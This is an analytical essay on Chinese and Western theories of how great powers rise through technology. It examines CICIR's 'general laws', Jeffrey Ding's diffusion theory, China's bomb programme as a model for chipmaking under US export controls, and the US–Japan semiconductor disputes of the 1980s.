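Germany is a bigger problem for Jin's account, because he credits the second industrial revolution to the Americans. Werner von Siemens built one of the first practical dynamos in 1866, Nikolaus Otto built the four-stroke engine in 1876, and Karl Benz built a petrol-driven car in 1885. By 1913 German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes. If countries come to set the world's rules by pioneering new industries, Germany should have set far more of those rules than it did.

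The timing also fits Jin's account poorly. The United States had a larger economy than Britain well before 1900, yet most world trade still used sterling in 1914. Two world wars then exhausted Britain and left its former customers in debt to America. Jin leaves the wars out of his explanation of British and American dominance and credits technology alone.

Many people outside China share Jin's view of pioneers. In *The Determining Elements of the New Great Power Competition*, a Harvard Kennedy School paper, Medzini (2024) also expects the first movers in critical technologies to dominate markets and shape international standards.

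### CICIR's general laws

Nine analysts share credit for CICIR's 2021 book *National Security and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, and its chapters carry no bylines. The Center for Strategic Translation has published one chapter in English as *General Laws of the Rise of Great Powers*. Dylan Levi King, who worked on the translation, thinks Zhang Yuncheng (张运成) of CICIR's world economy institute probably wrote the chapter. King also notes that CICIR writes for the leadership, or at least for the people who advise it.

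The analysts begin with population and territory, which they treat as the basis of power because a large country has workers, resources and a home market. Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands dominated through trade and naval force but faded quickly because their home populations were too small. Britain lasted longer. At its peak, the analysts write, it had 2 percent of the world's people but more than 30 percent of world GDP, a fifth of world trade and two-fifths of the trade in manufactures. Then larger countries industrialised and overtook it. Japan followed the same course a century later, becoming the world's second-largest economy before it ran short of workers and markets, while the United States had enough land and people to continue growing.

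The next law is that countries tend to rise in clusters, because capital and know-how spread most easily to places that are close by or politically friendly. British money and machinery went to France and North America, American industry moved to Japan and West Germany after 1945, and Japanese industry later moved to South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, then on to China. The analysts cite Argentina as a warning and, following the economist Dambisa Moyo, blame part of its decline on a 1944 decision to align with a weakening Britain instead of the United States.

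Most of the figures are about manufacturing. China made a third of the world's finished goods in 1750. Britain overtook it around 1860, and by 1900 the United States led, followed by Britain and Germany. In 1953 the United States made at least four times as much as the Soviet Union. By 2018 China led again, with 28 percent of world manufacturing. The analysts also put annual growth at about 0.5 percent in the seventeenth-century Netherlands, 2 percent in industrial Britain, 4 percent in nineteenth-century America and 8 to 10 percent in East Asia after 1950.

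The analysts also argue that a developing country should build its industries in the right order, starting with food and textiles and moving on to machinery, chemicals and electronics. The Soviet Union began with heavy industry and developed a lopsided economy. China copied it in the 1950s, and the analysts acknowledge that the Great Leap Forward destroyed the country's agricultural foundation. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors note that such frankness about a famine that killed tens of millions is unusual in Chinese official writing. In this account, China's growth took off after it turned to light industry in the 1980s.

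The law most relevant to AI concerns science. The analysts think a latecomer can close most of the gap by copying. Samuel Slater founded the American cotton industry in 1789 by rebuilding English spinning machinery from memory, and Japanese engineers took Western products apart after the Second World War. But to become the dominant power, a country has to make revolutionary inventions of its own, as Britain and the United States did. China was still far from doing this. The analysts credited the United States with 59 percent of the world's AI researchers and an overwhelming lead in AI and other advanced fields. They were encouraged that Chinese research spending had grown by 17.3 percent a year between 2000 and 2017, compared with 4.3 percent in the United States.

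The analysts think great powers decline when they close themselves off or lose control. They cite a Tsinghua University economist who says that a country that gives up manufacturing will gradually lose its ability to innovate. They think the United States harms itself by restricting immigration, since immigrants helped build the atomic bomb and Silicon Valley. They also warn that countries without a strong leader drift, and they praise Xi as the strong mast in rough seas. The editors call this part a transparent justification for concentrating power in his hands.

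### Wealth without security: the Song dynasty

The chapter's account of wealth turning into power does not fit the Song dynasty (960–1279). China then had paper money, printed books, gunpowder weapons and a large iron industry, and the CICIR analysts place it at the pinnacle of the world's science and economy. But it bordered the Khitan, Tangut and Jurchen states and later the Mongols, whose cavalry cancelled out the advantage of its wealth.

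In 1005 the Song court agreed to pay the Khitans silver and silk every year in exchange for peace. In 1127 the Jurchens took the capital, Kaifeng, and carried off the emperor and his father, who had recently abdicated. The dynasty survived in the south for another century and a half, until the Mongols conquered it.

The CICIR analysts stress the strength of the Song's enemy, whereas an older explanation is that Song officials despised soldiers and neglected defence. The translation's editors found that the analysts' passage closely follows the historian Tonio Andrade's *The Gunpowder Age* (2016). Andrade's explanation is more convincing. For decades the Song held off a Mongol army that had conquered territory from Kiev to Baghdad, which is hard to explain if they had neglected war.

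Song inventions also spread to the dynasty's enemies, who were less inventive but good at adopting what others had invented. By 1221 the Jurchens were throwing iron-cased gunpowder bombs at Song cities, and in 1273 the Mongols took the fortress of Xiangyang with the help of siege engines built by engineers from the Middle East.

The Song case appeals to analysts at a security think tank because it suggests that a rich and inventive China could still be in danger. But it has a serious weakness as a guide to the present, since the Song had nothing like a nuclear deterrent. It is also hard to reconcile with the laws, because the Song had people, land, industry and science, and the chapter attributes their failure to bad luck in their neighbours.

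### Do the laws rule anything out?

The CICIR analysts mostly looked at countries that rose and asked what they had in common. Testing a law of this kind also requires looking at countries that had the same advantages and did not rise. Two appear in the chapter's own figures: China and India were the world's largest manufacturers in 1750 and had enormous populations, but both then fell behind and came under foreign pressure. The analysts answer that China's huge population slowed its early industrialisation and was a burden again in 1978, but became an advantage once growth began. They may be right each time, but if a large population can either help or hurt, a forecaster can't tell from its size which will happen.

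The rule about small countries has the same weakness. The analysts write that a country without the basic endowments cannot become a great power, but also that strength in trade or war can make up for missing endowments, as it did for Portugal. They can use the first claim to explain failure and the second to explain success, so no small country's history could disprove their account.

Some of the laws are specific, and counterexamples to them are easy to find. Brazil sided with the United States in the Second World War while Argentina stayed neutral almost to the end, but neither became a great power. The Soviet Union built its industries in the wrong order and still became what the analysts themselves call a peer competitor of the United States. The order may matter more for living standards than for power.

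If the laws are true, several of them are bad news for China. Its population has been falling since 2022, and India's is now larger. It admits very few immigrants. It is also at odds with the country that leads in technology, and the analysts say Argentina and Eastern Europe lost their chance by being in that position. They wrote hopefully of the countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure, but those countries are mostly poorer than China and can't supply the technology it lacks.

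The chapter also gives no sources for its economic statistics, and some look wrong. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain's share of world GDP in 1870 at about 9 percent, less than a third of CICIR's figure. CICIR says the United States made 36 percent of the world's manufactures by the 1880s but took first place only in 1900, which makes little sense given that Britain had a third in 1870. The analysts seem to have combined two data series. In the League of Nations' figures, the United States reached 36 percent around 1913, while the dates of the other rankings match a series by Paul Bairoch that includes handicrafts. CICIR also reports that France had 102 governments between 1875 and 1940, lasting five months on average, which would account for only about 42 of the 65 years.

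In the translation, the analysts mistakenly credit Germany with producing half the world's synthetic fuel in the late nineteenth century, when hardly anyone made any. They or their translator probably meant synthetic dye, since the Chinese words for dye (染料) and fuel (燃料) differ by one character.

A few quotations differ in meaning from their originals. The chapter quotes the American journalist Fareed Zakaria as saying that the Chinese government's popularity helps it carry out its plans, but Zakaria wrote that "not having to respond to the public has often helped Beijing". The editors suspect that either the analysts or the translator of the Chinese edition introduced the change.

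Both the cases and the scholarship are largely Western. The analysts describe the rise of nine modern powers before China's: Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and Japan. All but Japan are European or American. The Mongols, who built the largest land empire in history from a very small population, appear only as enemies of the Song. Fifteen of the seventeen books in the bibliography are translations of foreign works, including Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. The chapter draws heavily on Kennedy and Samuel Huntington and offers little distinctively Chinese theory of power, though it uses lines of classical poetry as headings.

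### Jeffrey Ding's alternative

Jin and the CICIR analysts agree that a country has to lead in invention to lead the world. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries came out ahead in past industrial revolutions by spreading new technologies through their whole economies, whoever had invented them.

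Ding's theory is about the spread, or diffusion, of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in many industries and make other inventions more valuable. He contrasts it with the "leading sector" theory, in which a country dominates a new industry such as cotton or chemicals, earns monopoly profits while the industry is young and turns them into power. If leading sectors matter most, the gains should come early and be concentrated in a few industries, whereas gains from diffusion should come decades later and show up across the economy. Ding thinks diffusion depends mainly on "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools and professional bodies that train large numbers of ordinary engineers and connect them to industry.

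Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022) gives the British example. In the late 1700s, Henry Cort's puddling process made wrought iron cheap. Iron goods were never a large share of British exports, so they brought in little monopoly profit. The main benefit came around 1815, after cheap iron had led to precision machining and iron machinery in many trades.

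In his American case, Ding deals with the problem that Jin skips. He accepts that Britain, France and Germany were scientifically ahead of the United States in the late nineteenth century and made very sophisticated machine tools. But American manufacturers used such tools far more widely, to make standard, interchangeable parts. The Morrill Act of 1862 funded universities to teach the "mechanic arts", and by Ding's account the number of universities grew within a few decades from fewer than 20 to more than 100, many of which trained engineers. Germany had plenty of mechanical engineers too, but they concentrated on theory and had weak links to industry, so Germany fell behind America in productivity even though it led in chemistry.

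The third test is Japan, whose firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries in the 1980s. According to the leading-sector theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States. It did not, and Ding argues this was because computers spread faster through the rest of the American economy.

Ding's theory also fits some of CICIR's own evidence better. Slater's spinning machinery and Japan's copied products are examples of adopting other people's inventions. The CICIR analysts treat copying as a way to catch up and assume that taking the lead requires a different kind of effort. In Ding's American case, adoption was enough to take the lead as well.

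### Objections to Ding

In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) accept most of Ding's history but question whether his theory depends on hindsight. Daniel Drezner complains that the theory is of little use for the future unless someone can tell beforehand which technologies will be general-purpose. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen similarly worry that, because Ding does not specify which institutions work for building skill infrastructure, readers may infer that a country's institutions were good from the fact that the technology spread.

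The same faults weaken CICIR's laws, but Ding can partly answer them. Researchers have tried to identify general-purpose technologies early by counting how many kinds of patents use terms associated with them. Ding's article in China Leadership Monitor cites a similar study of job advertisements, which found that machine learning was more likely to be one than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. Governments without such tests have guessed badly. Xi was asking about 3D printing in 2013, and Jin was betting on graphene in 2019. Ding largely concedes the point about institutions, but replies that they still serve the same purpose even though their form has changed from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees.

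David Kang of the University of Southern California partly supports CICIR's first law. He thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States, because it had far fewer people. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per person to match its economy. Ding replies that efficiency matters as well as size, because a large poor country has to spend much of its income on its own people. At its peak in the early 1990s, Japan had about 71 percent of American GDP and 85 percent of American GDP per head. China now has about 65 percent of American GDP and is much further behind per head. That comparison uses market exchange rates, and China's economy is already larger after adjusting for prices. Population does seem to limit how large a rival's economy can grow, as CICIR's analysts say, but it does not determine how close a country gets to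 that limit.

Ding limits what the theory covers. He told an ECIPE (2025) podcast that he was explaining how technology contributed to Britain's rise, if technology was the driving force, and not offering a complete explanation of that rise. Ding (2023) cautioned the Senate Intelligence Committee that his argument concerned long-run economic growth and had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. For example, a country could be slow to spread AI through its factories and still use it to build dangerous weapons.

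Ding's timetable may not hold for AI. He suggested in 2022 that the effect on national productivity might take four decades to appear if AI followed the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies. The latest survey he could cite, from 2018, found only 3 percent of American firms adopting AI, and adoption has risen a great deal since. Factories had to be rebuilt to make good use of electric motors, whereas a firm can start using a language model through software it already has. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might even drive its own diffusion. But learning to reorganise work around AI could still take a long time.

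### Chinese scholars and the diffusion argument

Chinese assessments of Ding's book are harder to find in print than American ones, and all five reviewers in the roundtable work at American universities. But Chinese scholars have been working on the same question, some with state funding. A major National Social Science Fund project on what China can learn about its own modernisation from the rise and fall of modern great powers has supported at least two explanations that differ from Ding's.

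Tian Ye, who, like Jin, is a professor at Renmin University, argued in 2024 that states compete over technology because it brings increasing returns: an early advantage tends to grow. One result is the struggle over international technical standards. Tian's argument is closer to Jin's view than to Ding's, since increasing returns give a country a strong reason to be first.

In July 2026, Huang Qixuan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a theory of how great powers behave at different stages of an industrial revolution. Huang argues that early on, the leading powers have too many workers and too much factory capacity, so they turn to protectionism and expansion. Once the revolution matures, they favour open trade and the world becomes more stable. Huang draws this pattern from British and American history and sees the early phase again in current American policy. Huang treats China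 as an exception, a defender of openness thanks to its effective government. But foreign governments have complained for years about China's excess capacity in electric cars and solar panels, which by Huang's reasoning should push China towards protectionism and expansion too.

Chinese policy has moved closer to Ding's advice than these theories have. In 2022 he criticised both Beijing and Washington for concentrating on breakthroughs, and in 2023 he told the Senate that China had a "diffusion deficit" because it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative* calls the AI Plus opinions of August 2025 a blueprint for diffusion. Chinese planners may well have reached the idea without Ding, since Xi was already complaining in 2014 about knowledge going unused.

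Carrying out the plan will be harder. Besides tight local budgets and duplicated projects, Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* lists a shortage of venture capital and unexpected technical bottlenecks as possible obstacles. It also considers that the plan might work too well, spreading AI so fast that even an adaptable authoritarian state could not handle the social disruption. Ding's historical cases offer little guidance on that danger, because the technologies in them took decades to spread.

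## The bomb and satellite programme as a model for technology under embargo

"Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星) is the Chinese government's name for the programme that produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. The government coined the phrase in 1999. Some writers count the ballistic missile as the second "bomb", because the character 弹 can refer to either a bomb or a missile. China finished the work after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help and while the United States maintained a trade embargo. Chinese authors therefore use the programme to argue that a foreign cut-off can push a country to build what it used to import. The American chip controls of 2022 have made this argument more important.

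### How China built the bomb

In January 1955 Mao decided to build nuclear weapons, after President Eisenhower had threatened to use them against China during a crisis over Taiwan. The Soviet Union helped a great deal at first. Its geologists joined the search for uranium, and in 1957 it promised technical data and a prototype bomb. China began building a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou in 1958. As the alliance broke down, Nikita Khrushchev cancelled the nuclear help in June 1959, and in 1960 Moscow withdrew more than 1,400 advisers and technicians from China. The Chinese named their bomb project 596, after the year and month of the cancellation.

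By then the Great Leap Forward had caused a famine, and in 1961 and 1962 senior officials argued over whether the country could afford to continue the programme. In November 1962 Mao approved a fifteen-member commission under the premier, Zhou Enlai, with authority over every ministry. *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system* (Jiang, 2025) describes how the commission worked. The nuclear ministry set 1964 as the date of the first test and divided the job into tasks, each with a named person, a deadline and a method. When the ministry could not get what it needed, the commission went to whoever had it. In all, 26 ministries, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, institutes and universities took part.

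China's leaders also chose which projects to set aside. They shelved the nuclear submarine, keeping a small design team, and suspended the plutonium production line so that everyone could work on enriched uranium. China tested its first hydrogen bomb two years and eight months after its first atomic bomb, compared with more than seven years in the United States and more than eight in France. Jiang ranks China first for speed, though as a latecomer it had the advantage of knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

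Jiang also calls the programme cheap, but gives costs only for the American and Soviet ones. In *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), John Lewis and Xue Litai estimated that China spent about 10.7 billion yuan between 1955 and 1964. This was roughly two years of its entire defence budget, a large sum for a country that could not feed itself.

Some of the people who did the work also suffered badly. Prisoners helped build the test site at Lop Nur. During the Cultural Revolution, radicals and officials persecuted more than 4,000 staff at the nuclear weapons centre in Qinghai. More than 40 of them killed themselves, and the authorities executed five. Jiang leaves this out and remembers a time when people changed jobs overnight on the Party's orders and never asked for overtime pay.

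The programme also relied on foreign knowledge. In 1999 the government decorated 23 scientists for their work on it. Nineteen had studied abroad, most of them in the United States or Britain.

### The whole-nation system and key core technologies

Chinese writers call this the whole-nation system (举国体制), in which the state gathers money, people and institutions from across the country for one technical goal. It suited a planned economy, in which ministries owned the factories. Many of China's best engineers now work for companies with their own customers, and a commission can't simply reassign them. The "new-type" system (新型举国体制) is meant to keep effort concentrated while giving firms and markets a larger role.

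In February 2026 Wu Ji and colleagues at the military's National University of Defence Technology published a study of how China organises work on different technologies. According to The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026), the study says that in uncertain fields such as AI, several research teams try rival approaches at once. The state still runs projects like the BeiDou navigation satellites, which take decades and bring in little money directly. For chips and airliners, which could be very profitable, a large company acts as "chain leader" and coordinates suppliers, start-ups and universities, backed by government funds and orders. Although Wu's team want more mobilisation for weapons, they put chips outside the part of the system that most resembles the bomb programme.

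The state aims this system at "key core technologies" (关键核心技术). The Center for Strategic Translation's *Key Core Technologies* defines them as existing or emerging technologies that give critical strategic advantages to the countries that control them. In practice, Chinese leaders mostly use the phrase for things that Chinese firms can't make without foreign parts or expertise. It therefore overlaps with "chokepoint technology" but is broader, because it can include technologies that nobody has mastered yet.

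The idea predates Xi's rule. In a 2006 plan, the State Council warned that real core technologies "cannot be bought", though it expected Chinese firms to learn them by joining the world economy. Under the 2016 innovation outline, China was to build national research and industrial bases for ten fields by 2020, including high-end general-purpose chips and chipmaking equipment, and for nine more by 2030, including aircraft engines, robotics and brain science. The first ten also included genetically modified crops and water pollution control.

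In a chapter on the change in Chinese industrial policy, Ding Ke, an economist at Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, cites a Chinese advisory committee that in 2016 counted 287 core components, 268 key materials and 46 basic technologies for which China depended on foreigners. A list of 601 items is hard to reconcile with the bomb programme, whose leaders stopped even work on the submarine to concentrate resources. Economists cited by the Center for Strategic Translation found that much of the money goes to sectors where Chinese firms are already competitive or soon could be, which are not always the sectors where China is most exposed.

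### The embargo as a spur

Official historians begin their accounts of the programme with the foreign embargo. In *Formation process and contemporary value of “Two Bombs and One Satellite” spirit*, Wang Gong (2025), a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, writes that this spirit "took shape in a New China facing foreign blockade and containment". Wang traces the official "spirits" of China's crewed spaceflight, lunar and BeiDou programmes back to this one and says it still has important value.

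Jiang goes further and wants to revive the old institutions. To help weapons developers break "chokepoint" technologies, he proposes to "re-establish the Central Special Commission" that Zhou led. He also wants the state to tolerate research institutes that "only spend money and don't earn it". Jiang is a former Party official at a state uranium plant, so his article carries much less weight than a government plan, although it appeared in the academy's policy journal. The article is about advanced weapons and does not mention commercial chips or AI models.

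Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, applies the argument to the whole economy without using the bomb as an example. *Win the Tough Battle to Build a Science and Technology Power* (2026) warns that "without breakthroughs we will remain subject to others' control over the long term". It credits the new whole-nation system with a series of successful projects and calls for research into the science underlying chips and machine tools.

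An embargo might help because, as the Peking University political economist Lu Feng argued in *Faced with Technology Decoupling by the United States* (2023), American controls make it easier for Chinese chip firms to buy from one another. Before the controls, a chipmaker that tried an unproven Chinese machine took a risk that its competitors avoided by buying abroad. The management scholar Sun Xi describes the same problem in diesel engines in an interview that Sinification published in English as *China's Strategy of Industrial Abundance*. A research institute in Wuxi developed a working high-pressure fuel injection system, but no Chinese engine maker would adopt it because they all trusted Bosch and Denso more. The institute would have had some customers if Bosch had been banned.

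This is a more careful claim than saying that pressure makes people inventive, and it's probably right. It explains why an embargo would increase the use of Chinese equipment, but it doesn't show that China gets good equipment sooner than it would have by trading. The bomb doesn't show this either. Mao had good reason to value a bomb that was China's own, but China would probably have tested one earlier if Moscow had supplied the prototype it promised in 1957 instead of withdrawing its help.

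### A bomb compared with a chip

China's bomb engineers in 1964 had a fixed target, because a design good enough for 1945 still worked and a few crude bombs gave the country much of the protection that better ones would have. Chinese chipmakers have to catch up with rivals who keep improving their chips.

In February 2026, thirteen leading figures from China's chip industry and universities set out what they thought the industry could achieve in *Building an independent and controllable integrated circuit industry system* (Wang, Bu and colleagues, 2026). They admit that the industry is small, dispersed and weak. The first author, Wang Yangyuan, co-founded SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Their goals for 2030, according to heise's *Lithography systems*, are stable production at 14 nanometres and a trial line at 7 nanometres using only Chinese equipment. Smaller numbers mean newer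 generations. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, reached 7 nanometres in 2018 and plans to be four generations past it by the end of 2028. ASML's lithography machines are also advancing, and the newest weighs 150 tonnes and costs $350 million, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*

How much the gap matters depends on what the chips are for. According to a summary in the newsletter csloh, Lu thinks China should worry less about advanced chips and first build a complete domestic supply chain for chips of 28 nanometres and above. Cars, appliances and many weapons use chips like these, and the target is nearly as fixed as building the bomb was. Training AI models is different because a developer with weaker chips needs more of them, and more electricity, to do the same work.

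The state was the only customer for the bomb, needed only a small number and was willing to pay a high price. A chipmaker needs a high yield, meaning that most of the chips on each wafer have to work. SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips on older ASML machines, and heise reports that its yield is especially low and that production depends on heavy subsidies. The state could subsidise SMIC for years, as it did the bomb, but money can't fully make up for the faulty chips, because SMIC has a limited number of machines and every faulty chip leaves AI developers with fewer processors.

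ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which China has never been able to buy, contain more than 100,000 parts from over 5,000 suppliers. Jiang reports that China built its first nuclear submarine with some 46,000 pieces of equipment and the work of more than 2,000 organisations, so the number of parts may not be the main difficulty. But a lithography machine also has to place patterns with nanometre accuracy on thousands of wafers a day, at a cost customers will accept. Wang Yangyuan's group think that Chinese firms have made breakthroughs in the light source and the optics, and that the hard part now is fitting everything together. China has reportedly built a working prototype, but largely from parts of ASML machines.

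AI models resemble the bomb even less. Developers have no final design to work towards, and rivals release something better every few months. Unlike nuclear weapons designers, however, AI researchers publish many of their methods. DeepSeek, which found ways to use less computing power under the controls, was a private firm that grew out of a hedge fund. No commission assigned it the work, so its success is weak evidence for state mobilisation.

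Some Chinese analysts have tried to work out which approach suits which kind of project. Han (2025), in *Case study and enlightenment of key and core technology research*, compares successful Chinese technology drives by the maturity of the technology, market demand and how commercial the product was. This is a better starting point than assuming that the approach used for the bomb will also work for chips.

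### Chinese critics of state mobilisation

Sun Xi, who teaches at a Beijing business university, criticises how the state chooses its targets. A company runs into a chokepoint, officials turn it into a national project, and several years pass before anyone delivers a result, because the government plans such projects on an annual cycle. Sun calls this "remedial". He also objects to letting American restrictions determine what Chinese scientists work on, and says that copying the West's agenda leaves China "passive and beaten". Other Chinese writers use the same fear of being beaten to justify chokepoint projects.

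Sun's preferred example is medical imaging. In 2008 the company Mindray asked a state institute in Shenzhen to help it develop high-end ultrasound machines, a market then controlled by Philips, General Electric and Siemens. The partnership succeeded, while the related national projects generally lagged behind work of this kind. Sun concludes that companies should set more of the research questions, though he still wants the state to write standards and act as a major buyer. He also accepts that a company designing its own chips for televisions or air conditioners has an easier task than one making general-purpose processors, for which design and manufacturing are separate industries.

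Wang Yangyuan's group complain of almost the opposite problem. They say "national efforts" have not led to enough practical action and too many similar firms are fighting each other. They want mergers and a coordinated drive on lithography. Ma Si (2026) covered the appeal for China Daily in *Leading executives call for Chinese tech self-sufficiency plan*, so the authorities were evidently willing to let foreigners read it. The group includes the heads of companies that would probably receive the money, but they know the industry well and had little reason to exaggerate its weakness in public beyond what they needed to win support.

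Qiushi partly accepts both complaints. Its commentary praising the whole-nation system also says that research spending is not effective enough and echoes Xi's warning about regions duplicating one another's industries.

More basic criticism tends to come from economists with less stake in the system, or from abroad. The Peking University economist Zhang Weiying attacked the idea of a special "China model" in 2018 and 2019, and in Pekingnology's *Chinese economy hinges on market reform & rule of law* he puts freedom and law ahead of government spending. In a 2025 interview with the Chinese-language journal China Democracy Quarterly, Zhong Weifeng of George Mason University argued that two countries with the same capital, people and knowledge would produce quite different results under different institutions. The editors asked whether "overtaking on the bend", a popular Chinese phrase for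 leapfrogging, might become "overturning on the bend" if the state backed the wrong industries. Zhong also advises a pro-Trump think tank, which may affect his view of China's prospects.

### Chips and models under the controls

Before the controls, China was far from self-sufficient in chips. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) estimates that in 2021, after decades of state support, companies based in China made chips worth only 6.6 percent of what the country consumed.

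Chinese firms have since gained ground quickly at home. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon were set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers as Nvidia retreated. The mechanism that Lu described seems to be working, but American controls don't explain all of the shift. Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*, found that China's AI companies were buying more domestic chips partly because the government was pressing them to.

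China has also made real progress in chipmaking equipment. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July on lithography machines of the generation before extreme ultraviolet. American Affairs (2026) went further and announced an era of Chinese ascendancy in chipmaking equipment. In an opinion piece for Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times, Sun Yin noted that investment in chip equipment had doubled in 2025 and called this a "direct response" to the foreign blockade. His investment data include Taiwan, however, so some of the money may be unrelated to the blockade of the mainland. He also cites the third phase of the state chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan, which will matter more once it has produced factories.

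China's best AI chips still trail Nvidia's, though Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking many chips together, according to the Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Ma Tong (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum*, reported in Global Times that Huawei had brought its next processor, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027. Tobin (2026), in *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It’s Still Not Enough*, found that Chinese firms make fewer and slower chips than their foreign competitors. Li (2026), in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips*, cites limits on Huawei's capacity and software among the reasons Chinese AI developers have started designing their own processors.

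The strongest evidence for self-reliance is that Chinese developers now train large models without American chips. *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean report based on Global Times, describes several cases. In June the delivery company Meituan finished training its LongCat 2.0 model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. In December China Telecom released a model with 285 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. The company trained it on 8,192 Huawei chips using Chinese software, and adapted the model and training system to the chips, which increased the amount of data the chips could process by 15 to 30 percent. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has also trained a model on domestic chips.

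These cases show that China can train a large model on its own hardware, but not that it can match the best American models that way. Large American training clusters already held more than 100,000 chips in 2025, each more powerful than the Chinese chips. Until November 2026, when Washington extended its controls to overseas data centres, Chinese companies could rent American chips abroad, so the quality of Chinese models in general is a poor measure of Chinese chips.

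In December, Yan Junjie, who founded the Chinese AI company MiniMax, said his engineers had redesigned everything from the structure of their M4 model down to the hardware to use less computing power, as the argument that shortages spur innovation predicts. But he also called the lack of computing power the biggest constraint on M4, and gave the model 50 out of 100.

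## Japan and the Soviet Union as warnings

Chinese writers use the bomb programme as an example of success under an American embargo. They also study Japan and the Soviet Union, which came close to matching the United States and then fell back. Japanese companies sold half the world's chips in 1988 and a tenth thirty years later. The Soviet Union had caught up with American nuclear forces by the 1970s and broke apart in 1991. Many Chinese writers conclude from Japan's decline that Washington suppresses any technological challenger, even an ally. They conclude from the Soviet collapse that a challenger can also be drawn into ruinous spending to keep up with the United States.

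### Japan's quarrels with Washington

In 1976 Japan's trade ministry and five electronics companies began a joint research programme on dense, complex chips. Japanese firms did best in DRAM, the memory chips that hold a computer's working data. By 1986 they had about 46 percent of world chip sales, up from under 30 percent in the late 1970s, and nearly 80 percent of the DRAM market. Intel, which had sold the first successful DRAM chip, stopped making DRAM in 1985.

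In September 1985 the finance ministers of the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to weaken the dollar, a deal known as the Plaza Accord. A dollar bought about 240 yen before the accord and about 155 a year later, which made Japanese exports much more expensive for Americans.

The US–Japan semiconductor agreement followed in September 1986. American chipmakers had accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost (dumping) and of keeping foreigners out of the Japanese market. Japan promised to stop the dumping, and the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company's chips. In a confidential side letter, Japan also acknowledged American hopes that foreign firms would have more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, up from about 10 percent. In 1987, Ronald Reagan decided that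 Japan was not complying and put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of its goods, including computers and televisions.

The Toshiba affair became public that same spring. A Toshiba subsidiary had broken the Western allies' export rules by selling the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. Congress later banned the subsidiary's products and shut Toshiba itself out of most federal contracts, both for three years. Toshiba was then a leading maker of the newest memory chips, and Chinese diplomats now list it with France's Alstom and China's Huawei as companies that Washington attacked for being too successful. Their list omits Kongsberg, the Norwegian arms maker that supplied the machines' controllers. Congress punished Kongsberg too, although Norway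 had almost no chip industry.

In *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), the Chinese Foreign Ministry says that Washington forced Japan to sign the semiconductor agreement and that Japan's share of the world market fell from 50 percent to 10 percent as a result. It also blames the Plaza Accord for Japan's "three lost decades" of slow growth. A Chinese reader can fairly easily draw the lesson that China has little to gain from concessions, since being a democracy with American bases on its soil did not protect Japan.

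### How much of Japan's decline did Washington cause?

The ministry's two figures are right. Japan's own economy ministry puts the country's share of the chip market at 50.3 percent in 1988 and 10.0 percent in 2019. But the agreement dates from 1986, and Japan's share kept rising for two years after it. Part of that rise came from a stronger yen, which made Japanese sales look larger because statisticians count chip sales in dollars. But Japanese firms still had about 40 percent of the market in 1993, and most of the fall came after the agreement expired in 1996.

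By a rough calculation, the 20 percent target explains no more than a fifth of Japan's 40-point loss of world market share. Japan bought about 40 percent of the world's chips in the late 1980s, so when foreign firms went from 10 to 20 percent of that market, they gained about 4 percent of world sales. Their share in Japan later approached 30 percent, which would bring the gain to 8 percent of world sales at most. The target's true effect was probably smaller, since Japanese computer makers would have bought more of Intel's processors anyway.

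The minimum prices are harder to assess. They helped Japanese chipmakers at first, which made large profits in 1988 while American computer makers complained about the cost of memory. They also helped the Korean company Samsung, which had licensed a DRAM design from the American firm Micron in 1983 and could now expand without Japanese firms undercutting it. By 1992 Samsung was the world's largest DRAM maker. In *Chip War* (2022) the historian Chris Miller argues that Silicon Valley welcomed the Koreans because they weakened Japan. This supports the Chinese account better than anything in the Foreign Ministry's report, but nobody knows how much slower Samsung would have grown without the agreement.

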